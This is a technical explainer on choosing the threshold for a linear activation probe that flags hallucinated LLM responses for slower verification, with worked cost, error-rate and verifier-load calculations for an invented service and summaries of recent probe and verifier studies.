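# Setting the threshold of a probe that flags unreliable LLM responses, and what running it on every response costs in time

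## What the probe, its score and its threshold are

Large language models sometimes write things that are false or that their sources do not support. Such claims are usually called hallucinations, and a response that contains even one counts here as a hallucinated response. Checking each claim against outside evidence can catch many hallucinations, but it is slow and takes a lot of computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which takes several web searches and further model calls to check.

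A hallucination probe helps an operator choose which responses to check. The probe is a small classifier that scores each response using the internal numbers a language model already computes while writing it. The operator sets a threshold on that score. Responses that score at or below the threshold get a flag and go to a slower verifier, which may be a person or a second language model with search. The rest go straight to the user.

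Suppose a service answers 100,000 requests a day. One response in ten is hallucinated, the verifier takes 1.5 seconds per response, and the operator has 500 labeled responses, of which 50 are hallucinated and 450 are sound (free of hallucinations). A low score means the response is probably wrong. Many papers use the opposite scale, where a high score signals a hallucination. Subtracting such a score from 1 converts it to the scale used here, and a rule that picks the highest score must then pick the lowest.

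### From activations to one score per response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called the token's activations at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 activations per token. The model computes these activations to generate its next token, whether or not anyone reads them.

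A linear probe takes the activations $h$ of one token at one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. A sigmoid function then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant from labelled examples and does not change the language model. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training had produced the weights 0.6, 0.9 and −0.4 with a constant of 0.5. A token with activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 gives 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65. Another token, with activations 0.5, −2.0 and 1.0, gives 0.3 − 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −1.4, and the sigmoid of −1.4 is about 0.20, a lower score that marks this token as much more suspect.

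A response has many tokens but needs one score, so the operator must pool the token scores into a single number. Suppose a five-token response has the token scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.80, and the 0.20 falls on a wrong year. The last token's score is 0.80, the mean is 0.68 and the minimum is 0.20. If the probe flags responses that score below a threshold of 0.40, it flags this one only when the operator uses the minimum.

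There is a good case for using the minimum token score to catch small factual errors. Obeso and colleagues score a name or date by its most suspicious token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the error may be only in the final digits, and a mean would dilute that signal. However, a longer response has more chances of containing one stray low score. The other common choice is the last token's score, because that token's activations are thought to carry information about everything before it. A detector can also pool the activations before scoring them. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of condensing a question's activations before classifying them, and the last token beat the mean and the maximum by 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points on the paper's ranking measure. Its detector is a small neural network, so the result is only a hint about linear probes.

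The best layer and token to read also differ between models. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained separate linear probes at many combinations of layer and token. On questions about film casts, performance fell by about 7 points when they used the best position for Mistral-7B on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. An operator therefore has to choose the layer and the pooling rule for each model before setting a threshold, because changing either one changes the scores.

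*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the activations before the model begins to answer from probes that read them after the answer is written. In all twelve pairings of model and dataset that Bhatnagar and colleagues tried, probes ranked responses better when they used the answer's tokens as well as the question. The probe in the invented service scores finished responses.

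### The four outcomes and the AUROC

Once a threshold is in place, every response ends up in one of four cells. Here is one day at the invented service under one possible threshold:

| | Flagged (goes to the verifier) | Not flagged (goes to the user) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated: 10,000 | 7,000 caught | 3,000 missed |
| Sound: 90,000 | 9,000 flagged for nothing | 81,000 rightly passed |

The miss rate is the share of hallucinated responses that the probe fails to flag, here 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%. The false-flag rate is the share of sound responses that it flags, here 9,000 out of 90,000, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all responses that are hallucinated, also 10%. Together they fix the flag share, the fraction of all traffic that goes to the verifier:

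$$\text{flag share} = \text{base rate} \times (1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false-flag rate}$$

This comes to 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16, or 16,000 verifier calls a day. More than half of those calls check sound responses, even though the false-flag rate is only 10%, because sound responses outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To compare probes without committing to a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the false-flag rate as the threshold slides from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it has a plainer meaning, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) writes it that way, as a probability about pairs. In the low-is-bad direction it reads

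$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{hallucinated}} < s_{\text{sound}})$$

for one response drawn at random from each group, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1.0 is perfect order. The operator's 50 hallucinated and 450 sound responses form 22,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90, which is what the invented probe has, means that about 20,250 of them come out in the right order.

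The number of hallucinations that get through depends on the threshold as well as the AUROC. If the probe's raw sums (before the sigmoid) follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group, the same probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can produce the results in the table above or, at a higher threshold, miss only 10% of hallucinations and flag 30% of sound responses. The higher threshold lets 1,000 hallucinations a day through instead of 3,000, but requires 36,000 verifier calls instead of 16,000.

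### Two meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses the word calibration for two different jobs, and mixing them up leads to bad thresholds.

Probability calibration means making scores match frequencies. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, puts it in terms of trust: a detector's 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of hallucination. With the scale turned round, about 20% of the responses that score near 0.2 should prove sound. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Ranking and probability calibration can come apart. The detector with the smallest gap in *HalluScan*, 0.083, came only fourth of six by AUROC, while the one that came second by AUROC had a gap of 0.372. (None of these detectors ranked well in absolute terms: the second-placed one reached 0.638.)

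Calibrating a threshold means setting it so that an error rate meets a target, such as a miss rate of at most 10%. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* calibrates its threshold in this sense, using out-of-fold scores, which are scores for examples the probe did not train on. The scores need not be probabilities, because the error rates depend only on how many hallucinated and sound responses fall on each side of the threshold.

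A good ranking guarantees neither. Halving every score the invented probe gives would not change the order of any pair, so the AUROC would stay at 0.90. But every score would then be at or below 0.5, so a threshold left at 0.5 would send all 100,000 responses to the verifier.

A threshold can be badly chosen even when the probe's scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities. Suppose each score were exactly the probability that the response is sound. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag the responses that are at least as likely to be hallucinated as not. But only one response in ten is hallucinated, so a response needs strong evidence against it to be flagged. On the same bell curves as before, this threshold misses about 62% of hallucinations. The value 0.5 is nonetheless a common default. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) applies it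 to all its probes and reports accuracies of 0.80 or more on its natural-language benchmarks. Accuracy is a poor guide for the invented service, because a filter that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate.

### How well probes rank responses

The invented AUROC of 0.90 is near what recent work reports, though the settings matter a good deal.

To test probes on long answers with many checkable details, Obeso and colleagues collected answers to thousands of fact-seeking prompts about general topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial language model, then searched the web for each entity in the answers (a person, a date, a cited work) and labelled it as supported or not. They trained a linear probe on these labels, token by token, at a point about 95% of the way up the model's layers. For the two main models, the training data came to about 25,000 samples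 from five models. They compared the probe with three measures of the model's uncertainty: how improbable its chosen tokens were (perplexity), how widely probability was spread over possible next tokens (entropy), and how much the meaning varied across repeated samples (semantic entropy). The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for the best of those three measures in each case.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: linear probe | Llama-3.1-8B: best uncertainty measure | Llama-3.3-70B: linear probe | Llama-3.3-70B: best uncertainty measure |
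|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probe leads clearly on long answers. On short answers and mathematics, it leads for the larger model but falls slightly behind for the smaller one. A stronger variant adds small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the language model and reaches 0.894 and 0.905 on LongFact. Unlike a plain linear probe, these adapters can change what the model writes.

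On MATH the researchers scored whole solutions, but elsewhere the AUROC is for single entities. A long response may contain dozens of these, so an operator who flags whole responses has to measure the AUROC again at that level. The labels are also noisy, as a human annotator agreed with the automatic ones in 84% of 50 cases. Even with these AUROCs, at a false-flag rate of 10% the linear probe missed 41% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers from the 8B model and 35% in those from the 70B model. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production, partly because when they had the system withhold every flagged answer, a meaningful drop in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. If a verifier checks the flagged responses instead, a false flag leads only to an extra check and some waiting, but the missed hallucinations remain just as serious.

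*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares a plain linear probe with twelve more elaborate designs, including some that track how activations change from layer to layer and some that first compress the activations to a few dimensions. On average across three models and three datasets, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.952, and eleven of the alternatives scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth, a method for moving a probe between datasets, has no comparable score. A small neural network reading the same layer scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in every case.

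Their explanation is geometric. Subtracting the average activations of the factual texts from those of the hallucinated texts gives a single direction, the mean shift. Scoring texts only by their position along this direction gives an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction lowers detection to 0.499, which is chance. If most of the signal is a shift between two averages, a weighted sum is well suited to detecting it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* provides similar evidence, with nearly identical AUROC curves for linear and non-linear probes in three model families.

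The 0.952 should not be used for planning, because Lee and colleagues worked with ready-made pairs of correct and hallucinated texts, not with responses the model had written itself. In a small pilot, they took the mean-shift direction from such pairs and applied it to a model's own answers, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. A probe for live traffic has to train on live responses, and the case for a simple probe is weaker there. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used models' own answers in 15 combinations of model and dataset. Their design, which treats all layers and tokens as though they were an image, beat the best linear probe in 14 of the 15, by between 0.5 and 7 points. However, it trained on data from all 15 combinations, which few operators will have. Lee and colleagues also cite *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) as a case where a non-linear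 probe beats a linear one on free-form text. A linear probe looks like the right place to start, though a bigger probe might add a few points of AUROC. The threshold works the same way for both.

### The model's own confidence as a rival

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and averaging those probabilities gives a confidence score that needs no training at all. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that this simple score often ranks answers better than a linear probe. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. The probe was slightly ahead for the two smallest models. Confidence was ahead for the five models from 410 million parameters up, by 0.023 to 0.101 in AUROC according to their results table. (Their abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for one model, which the table does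 not bear out.)

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report the opposite. In all 15 of their combinations, a linear probe beat every score they built from token probabilities by at least 7 points. Both papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions. Roy and colleagues report 0.671 for the probe and 0.752 for confidence, while Bar-Shalom and colleagues report 0.871 and 0.697.

Most of the disagreement is about the probe, and a likely cause is which tokens it reads. Roy and colleagues took activations only from the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, while their confidence score used the whole answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues got 0.754 from a probe on the first answer token and 0.871 from one on the last. The 500 questions also provided little training data for a probe that uses thousands of activations. So the contrary finding probably applies more to probes that read early tokens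 and train on little data than to probes in general. However, entropy also beat the linear probe on short trivia answers in the 8B model that Obeso and colleagues tested, even though that probe had plenty of training data.

A probe is most clearly useful on long responses, where uncertainty measures do badly. It can also give a warning before the first token appears, which output confidence can't do because it needs output. Roy and colleagues see this as the probe's main use, although their evidence that the signal peaks early is thin. The peak was statistically significant in two of seven models, and in only one after correction for multiple tests. Bhatnagar and colleagues report more encouraging results, with AUROCs from 0.712 to 0.873 from the question alone, and they send low-scoring questions to a stronger model, much as the invented service does. For short factual answers, it makes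 sense to compute both the probe score and output confidence on the same labelled responses and compare them. An operator who can read activations can normally read token probabilities as well, and if confidence performs better, the operator can set a threshold on it in the same way.

### Access to the activations

To use the probe, the operator must be able to read the model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do this, as can a developer with its own model. A customer who calls a closed model through an API gets text and perhaps some token probabilities, but not activations.

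The customer can partly get around this by feeding the closed model's response into an open model and probing the open model's activations as it processes the text. Obeso and colleagues tried this across five open models with their LoRA probes, and the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the same probe achieved on its own model's text. However, running a second model over every response gives up much of the computation the probe would otherwise save. Their probes also did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge needed to recognise when a larger one is right. Closed commercial models are often much larger than any model an operator would want to run for this purpose, so the losses may be greater for them than in that experiment.

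## Choosing a target: missed hallucinations against verifier calls

How many extra verifier calls it takes to catch more hallucinations depends on how far the scores of hallucinated and sound responses overlap. The two bell curves of equal width from the earlier example, known as normal curves, make this easy to work out. Measure everything in standard deviations, and put the centre of the hallucinated curve at 0 and the centre of the sound curve at $d$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$, a threshold at $t$ gives

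$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{false-flag rate} = \Phi(t - d), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

An AUROC of 0.90 requires $d = 1.81$. For a miss rate of 10%, the threshold must be 1.28, because 90% of the hallucinated curve lies below that point. About 30% of the sound curve also lies below it, since $\Phi(1.28 - 1.81) = \Phi(-0.53) \approx 0.30$. The verifier therefore receives 9,000 hallucinated responses and about 26,800 sound ones a day. The same steps, with unrounded rates, give the other rows.

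| Miss rate | False-flag rate | Missed hallucinations a day | Verifier calls a day | Share of flags that are right | Chance that a response exactly at the threshold is hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 100 | 72,600 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 43% | 500 | 48,500 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 1,000 | 35,800 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 2,000 | 22,900 | 35% | 11% |
| 30% | 10% | 3,000 | 15,900 | 44% | 18% |
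| 50% | 3% | 5,000 | 8,100 | 61% | 36% |

Each additional hallucination takes more verifier calls to catch as the miss rate falls. Lowering the miss rate from 20% to 10% catches 1,000 more hallucinations with 12,900 more calls, or about 13 calls each. Going from 10% to 5% takes about 25 calls for each one, and going from 5% to 1% takes about 60. This is because the responses newly flagged as the threshold rises are increasingly likely to be sound, as the last column shows.

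Real probes fit this model fairly well, at least at a false-flag rate of 10%. Obeso and colleagues tested their linear probes on a second set of long answers, LongFact++, where the AUROC was 0.868 for the 8B model and 0.894 for the 70B model. At that false-flag rate, the probes caught 62% and 70% of the hallucinated entities. Two normal curves of equal width with those AUROCs predict 62% and 68%. The top rows of the table are less certain, because they depend on the hallucinations whose probe scores are most like those of sound answers. If a few percent of a language model's mistakes come with activations no different from those of a correct answer, reaching a miss rate of 1% will take far more than 72,600 calls.

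### What the base rate does to the same threshold

Suppose the operator keeps the threshold that misses 10% of hallucinations, and a better language model lowers the base rate from 10% to 2%. The probe now catches 1,800 of the 2,000 hallucinated responses and still flags 30% of the 98,000 sound ones. This results in about 31,000 verifier calls a day, only 13% fewer than before, even though the number of hallucinations has fallen by 80%.

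Only about 6% of the flags are now right, against 25% before. Bayes' rule gives this directly when it is written in odds:

$$\text{odds that a flag is right} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{1 - \text{miss rate}}{\text{false-flag rate}}$$

The second fraction depends on the probe and its threshold. Here it is 0.90/0.298, or about 3. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a flag is right are 1/9 × 3, or one right flag for every three wrong ones. At 2%, they are 1/49 × 3, or about one right flag for every sixteen wrong ones.

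The same arithmetic is a practical problem for conferences that screen papers for invented references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested automatic citation checkers on 1,119 bibliography entries, some real and some with planted errors. They calculated that if 2% of citations were hallucinated, which they consider realistic for a conference, the best checkers would give one true hallucination for every 6 to 10 flags, and the most aggressive fewer than one in 35, even with detection rates of 87% or more. A person has to review every flag, so Kim and colleagues treat the false-flag rate as the main obstacle to using a checker. Many more wrong flags are acceptable when an automatic verifier checks them, at 1.5 seconds a call, instead of a person.

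An operator can also raise the base rate of hallucination among the responses the probe scores by filtering out requests that don't need factual checking. HaluGate, the hallucination checker described in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), uses a lightweight classifier to decide whether a request needs checking, and skips its detector if it doesn't. If half of the requests need checking, this roughly halves the compute spent on detection. The reduction in false flags may matter more. Suppose half of the invented service's requests are for things like poems and rewording, and none of those responses is hallucinated. Skipping them removes about 14,900 false flags a day, which cuts verifier calls from 35,800 to 20,900 without adding any misses. A real classifier would wrongly skip some factual requests, and the responses to those would go unchecked.

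### A cap on misses, a cap on calls, or the lowest cost

The acceptable false-flag rate depends on what a flag triggers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-flag rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They judge both too weak to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They think a probe could work at false-flag rates of 20% to 40% as a first filter before a check that takes more compute.

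A cap on the miss rate suits a service where an uncaught hallucination does serious harm that nobody wants to put a price on, such as one that answers questions about drug doses. The operator picks the threshold that meets the cap with the fewest verifier calls, however many that is. The miss rate is uncertain, because only 50 hallucinated responses are available to measure it. The verifier also needs spare capacity, because the number of calls changes with the traffic. If the base rate of hallucinations doubled to 20% and the probe ranked responses as well as before, a threshold with a 10% miss rate would need 41,800 calls instead of 35,800. The number of misses would also double, to 2,000, because the cap limits only the share of hallucinations that are missed.

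A cap on verifier calls makes more sense when the verifier is a team of people or a fixed set of machines. The operator decides how many responses it can check and flags that many, lowest scores first. With 20,000 calls a day, the invented probe catches about 7,600 hallucinations, whereas checking a random fifth of the traffic would catch 2,000. The same comparison is worth making for any real probe, because it separates the benefit of the ranking from the benefit of checking more responses. The weakness of a fixed cap is that more hallucinations reach users when the base rate rises. If it doubled, the operator would still check 20,000 responses a day, but misses would rise from about 2,400 a day to 6,700.

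McKenzie and colleagues also cap their calls by sending on a fixed share of cases, but they choose the cases with probe scores closest to the median. This works on their test sets because half the cases are high-stakes, so the median falls roughly between the two groups. At the invented service, the median lies well within the scores of the sound responses. If the service sent the middle 20% of responses by score to the verifier, it would check only about 550 of the 10,000 hallucinated ones. Most of the others would score below that band.

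If the operator can measure the cost of a verifier call and of an uncaught hallucination in the same unit, usually money, they need neither cap. The best threshold is then the one with the lowest expected total cost.

### The cost rule

Take a response whose probability of being hallucinated is $p$, given its probe score. Let $c$ be the cost of a verifier call, $L$ the loss when a hallucination reaches the user, and $v$ the share of flagged hallucinations that the verifier catches. Passing the response on has an expected cost of $pL$. Flagging it costs $c$ for certain, plus $p(1-v)L$ for the hallucinations that the verifier lets through. Flagging is cheaper when

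$$c + p(1-v)L < pL, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{vL}$$

Suppose a verifier call costs 1 cent, an uncaught hallucination costs 25 cents in complaints and corrections, and the verifier catches 80% of the hallucinations it sees. The operator should then flag every response whose chance of being hallucinated is above 1/(0.8 × 25) = 5%. The 25-cent loss is invented, but the other two figures are realistic for an automatic verifier. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a language model re-checked flagged claims. Its 906 judgements cost $6.34, or about 0.7 cents each, and it confirmed 79% to 85% of the true hallucinations.

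On the normal curves, the 5% point falls at a miss rate of about 9%. Here is what a day costs at that threshold and at some others:

| Policy | Verifier calls | Hallucinations that reach users | Cost a day (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Miss rate 20% | 22,900 | 3,600 | 1,129 |
| Miss rate 9% (the cost rule) | 37,000 | 2,750 | 1,057 |
| Miss rate 5% | 48,500 | 2,400 | 1,085 |
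| Verify everything | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The cost curve is flat near its minimum. Any threshold with a miss rate between 5% and 20% has a cost at most 7% above the lowest, so an operator can get most of the benefit with rough estimates of $c$ and $L$. By the same rule, the default threshold of 0.5 is right only if an uncaught hallucination costs exactly twice as much as a verifier call, even with perfectly calibrated scores and a perfect verifier.

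When the base rate changes, the cutoff stays at 5% but the corresponding score changes. At a base rate of 2%, a response must score lower to have a 5% chance of being hallucinated. The best threshold now misses 35% of hallucinations, makes only 8,800 verifier calls and costs 328 dollars a day. Keeping the old threshold would cost 460 dollars a day, only slightly less than the 500 dollars it would cost to verify nothing.

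An operator whose probe scores are not calibrated probabilities can instead try each candidate threshold on the labelled responses, count both kinds of error, scale the counts to the real traffic, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. This gives the same threshold, apart from sampling error, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

#### Weights on error rates

Some developers weight the error rates instead of putting a price on each error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind for probes that detect attempted cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than hallucinations in its responses. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and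 2 to false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

These weights apply to error rates, so they don't mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. A 1% error rate on ordinary traffic affects far more prompts than a 1% error rate on attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the weights would treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The same conversion for the invented service gives the miss rate about 2.1 times the weight of the false-flag rate. Misses get more weight here, whereas false alarms get more in the other set, mainly because hallucinations are common in the example and attacks are rare in real traffic, and because a false flag here leads only to a one-cent check.

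The choice of weights strongly affects the error rates. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and changed it when the probes missed too many. With a weight of 1, the probe design they selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6% and raised false alarms on 0.7%. An operator who uses weights should therefore check both error rates before accepting the threshold.

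### How the verifier's mistakes limit the system

A hallucination reaches the user if the probe fails to flag it or if the verifier clears it. For a probe with miss rate $m$, the share that gets through is

$$1 - v(1 - m)$$

With a verifier that catches 80%, a probe miss rate of 10% lets 28% of hallucinations through. Lowering the miss rate to 5% reduces this to 24%, and flagging every response reduces it only to 20%. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), a paper on checking generated video, states the general rule that a probe with a verifier behind it is never safer than the verifier running on everything. An operator who has promised to stop 90% of hallucinations can't do so with this verifier at any threshold. Spending money on a better verifier may also catch more hallucinations than spending it on more calls. Raising the verifier's catch rate $v$ from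 80% to 90% at a miss rate of 10% catches 900 more hallucinations a day with the same number of calls, while cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5% catches 400 more and takes 12,700 extra calls.

Verifiers also wrongly reject some sound responses, and at a 10% miss rate the invented verifier receives three sound responses for every hallucinated one. The citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested varied widely in both kinds of error. The last two columns below apply those checkers' error rates to the invented service. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume the rates would be the same on flagged responses as on bibliography entries.

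| Verifier | Hallucinated entries caught | Real entries wrongly rejected | Caught, out of 9,000 flagged hallucinations | Wrongly rejected, out of 26,800 flagged sound responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 4,300 | 1,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 8,200 | 4,300 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 8,700 | 12,800 |

GPT-5.1 with lookups rejects so many real entries because it tends to flag one as soon as a single database has no match, and every database lacks some real papers. These rates also vary with the instructions and the data. In a smaller test, changing only the wording of the instructions moved a checker's false-flag rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 41% of real entries in the main set and 76% in a set of more recent papers. An operator therefore has to measure $v$ and the rate of wrong rejections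 on its own flagged responses, with a person judging whether the verifier was right. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, human auditors found that the verifier was wrong in 235 of the 606 cases it had flagged. A second verifier was little help, because it repeated the mistake in 113 of those 235.

With a verifier like this, more checking can make the service worse. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 5% of sound responses. It then rejects more sound responses than hallucinated ones in any group where fewer than 5.9% are hallucinated. The table of thresholds reaches that point just before a miss rate of 10%, and any higher threshold adds groups in which the verifier rejects more sound responses than hallucinated ones. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a similar effect in coding agents. An agent solved 72.3%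 of its tasks when one trained verifier checked only 0.47% of its steps, but 67.2% when the verifier checked them all.

The cost rule can take this into account. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share $f$ of sound responses and each wrong rejection costs $R$, the operator should flag when

$$p > \frac{c + fR}{vL + fR}$$

With $f$ at 5% and $R$ at 5 cents, the cutoff in the example rises from 5% to 6.2%. If a wrong rejection costs 25 cents, as much as an uncaught hallucination, the cutoff is 10.6%, close to the threshold with a 20% miss rate. $R$ depends on what the service does after a rejection, since a needless warning annoys the reader but a needless block withholds a correct answer. HaluGate lets an operator block the response, put a warning in front of it, pass the result to other software or only log it.

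### One threshold or two

So far every flagged response has gone to the verifier. With two thresholds, the service passes responses with high scores, verifies those in the middle and rejects the lowest-scoring ones outright, for example by withholding the answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows mathematically that the best policies for combining a check that takes little compute with a stronger one have this form.

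The lower threshold follows from the same kind of comparison as the cost rule. Rejecting a response without checking it costs $R$ whenever the response was sound, or $(1-p)R$ on average. If the verifier never rejects a sound response, outright rejection is cheaper than verification when

$$p > \frac{R - c}{R + (1-v)L}$$

With $R$ at 5 cents and the other figures as before, this comes to (5 − 1)/(5 + 5) = 40%. On the normal curves, the service would reject about 4,700 hallucinated responses and 2,600 sound ones a day without checking them. This would save 7,300 verifier calls and stop about 930 hallucinations that the verifier would have cleared. The daily cost would fall from 1,057 dollars to about 880. However, more than a third of the rejected answers would be sound. If losing a sound answer costs 25 cents instead of 5, the cutoff rises to 80%, and the service would reject only the responses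 with the very lowest scores. A second threshold is therefore worth having mainly when answers are cheap to withhold or regenerate, or when the verifier is expensive or unreliable.

In experiments, using two thresholds reduced the number of verifier calls, though by varying amounts. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used two thresholds to detect hallucinations without using activations. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how well they agreed. They treated strong agreement as sound and strong disagreement as hallucinated, and used a second language model to help decide the cases in between. With the strongest verifier, they kept 95% of the improvement in AUROC while making 13.5% to 28% fewer verifier calls. Keeping 70% of the improvement took fewer than half of the calls. When the verifier was weaker than the model it was checking, results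 peaked at an intermediate number of calls and then got worse.

In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) aimed to pass at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 20% of correct ones. Their method chooses between two small language models for the first check and adjusts both thresholds as results come in. It met both targets on all four test sets while sending 15% to 25% of responses to the verifier. An existing method that uses only one model for the first check had the same target but passed between 26% and 84% of the wrong answers on the same data. Hajihashemi and Shen counted the verifier as always right, even on the two test sets where it was a language model, so their results leave out the verifier errors described above.

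Kramár and colleagues report the most striking saving, from combining their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They passed prompts the probe scored as clearly harmless, treated clearly malicious ones as attacks and sent the rest to the larger model. They report that deferring about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the language model's cost. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because 8% of the calls should cost about a twelfth as much as all of them unless the deferred prompts are unusually short. An appendix gives the deferred share for the same setting as about 3%, which is closer to the reported cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are.

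Their result supports using a probe to decide when to run a better check, and here too, deferring more cases beyond the best point increased the error. But the fiftyfold saving doesn't predict what the invented service would save. A probe can classify most prompts alone when nearly all of them are plainly harmless, but a hallucination probe with an AUROC of 0.90 has to send more than a third of its traffic to the verifier to miss only one hallucination in ten.

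## Building the labelled calibration set

The miss rates and verifier counts so far come from idealised bell curves. A real operator has to estimate them from a calibration set, which consists of labelled responses that were not used to train the probe. At the invented service, this is the set of 500 responses.

### Train and freeze first, label afterwards

The operator first trains the probe and chooses a layer and a pooling rule, then freezes everything that can change a score, including the language model, the prompt template, the pooling rule and the probe. After the freeze, the operator collects fresh responses from the system, scores them and labels them. If someone later rewrites the prompt template, the activations change, and the old scores no longer describe the running system.

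A threshold set on the probe's own training responses would look far better than it is. A linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, and with fewer training responses than weights, it can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Every hallucinated training response would then score below every sound one, so a threshold between the two groups would miss no hallucinations in the training set, but it would miss some in new responses. Limiting the size of the weights during training reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

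Choosing between options on the calibration set causes a milder form of the same problem. An operator who tries ten pooling rules on that set and keeps the best one has partly fitted the rule to those 500 responses. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tuned thresholds for measures of text similarity and treated a threshold's performance on its own tuning data as an optimistic upper bound. For their main estimate, they chose each threshold on two thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. An operator with too few labels for separate sets can similarly train the probe on four fifths of the responses, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every response has been scored. However, the scores then come from five slightly different probes, none of which is the deployed probe.

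Even a careful split can fail if near-duplicate responses land on both sides. If forty customers ask about the same refund rule, the answers will be almost identical, and training the probe on one is in effect training it on all of them. Responses that share a question, a source document or a conversation therefore belong on the same side of the split. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which deals with hallucinations in image descriptions, grouped its data by image because the same images appeared repeatedly.

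Obeso and colleagues kept the same 2,000 long-answer test prompts out of training for all five of their models. They kept training and test trivia questions separate only within each model, so a question in one model's training data could be in another's test data. Because the probes for the two main models trained on responses from every model, some trivia questions may have appeared in both training and testing, and the trivia AUROCs may be slightly too high.

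### What to label

The threshold acts on whole responses, so each response eventually needs a single label. A response is labelled hallucinated if it contains at least one false claim, a rule Valjakka and colleagues also use. This makes long responses much more likely to get that label. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, a response with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing a false one.

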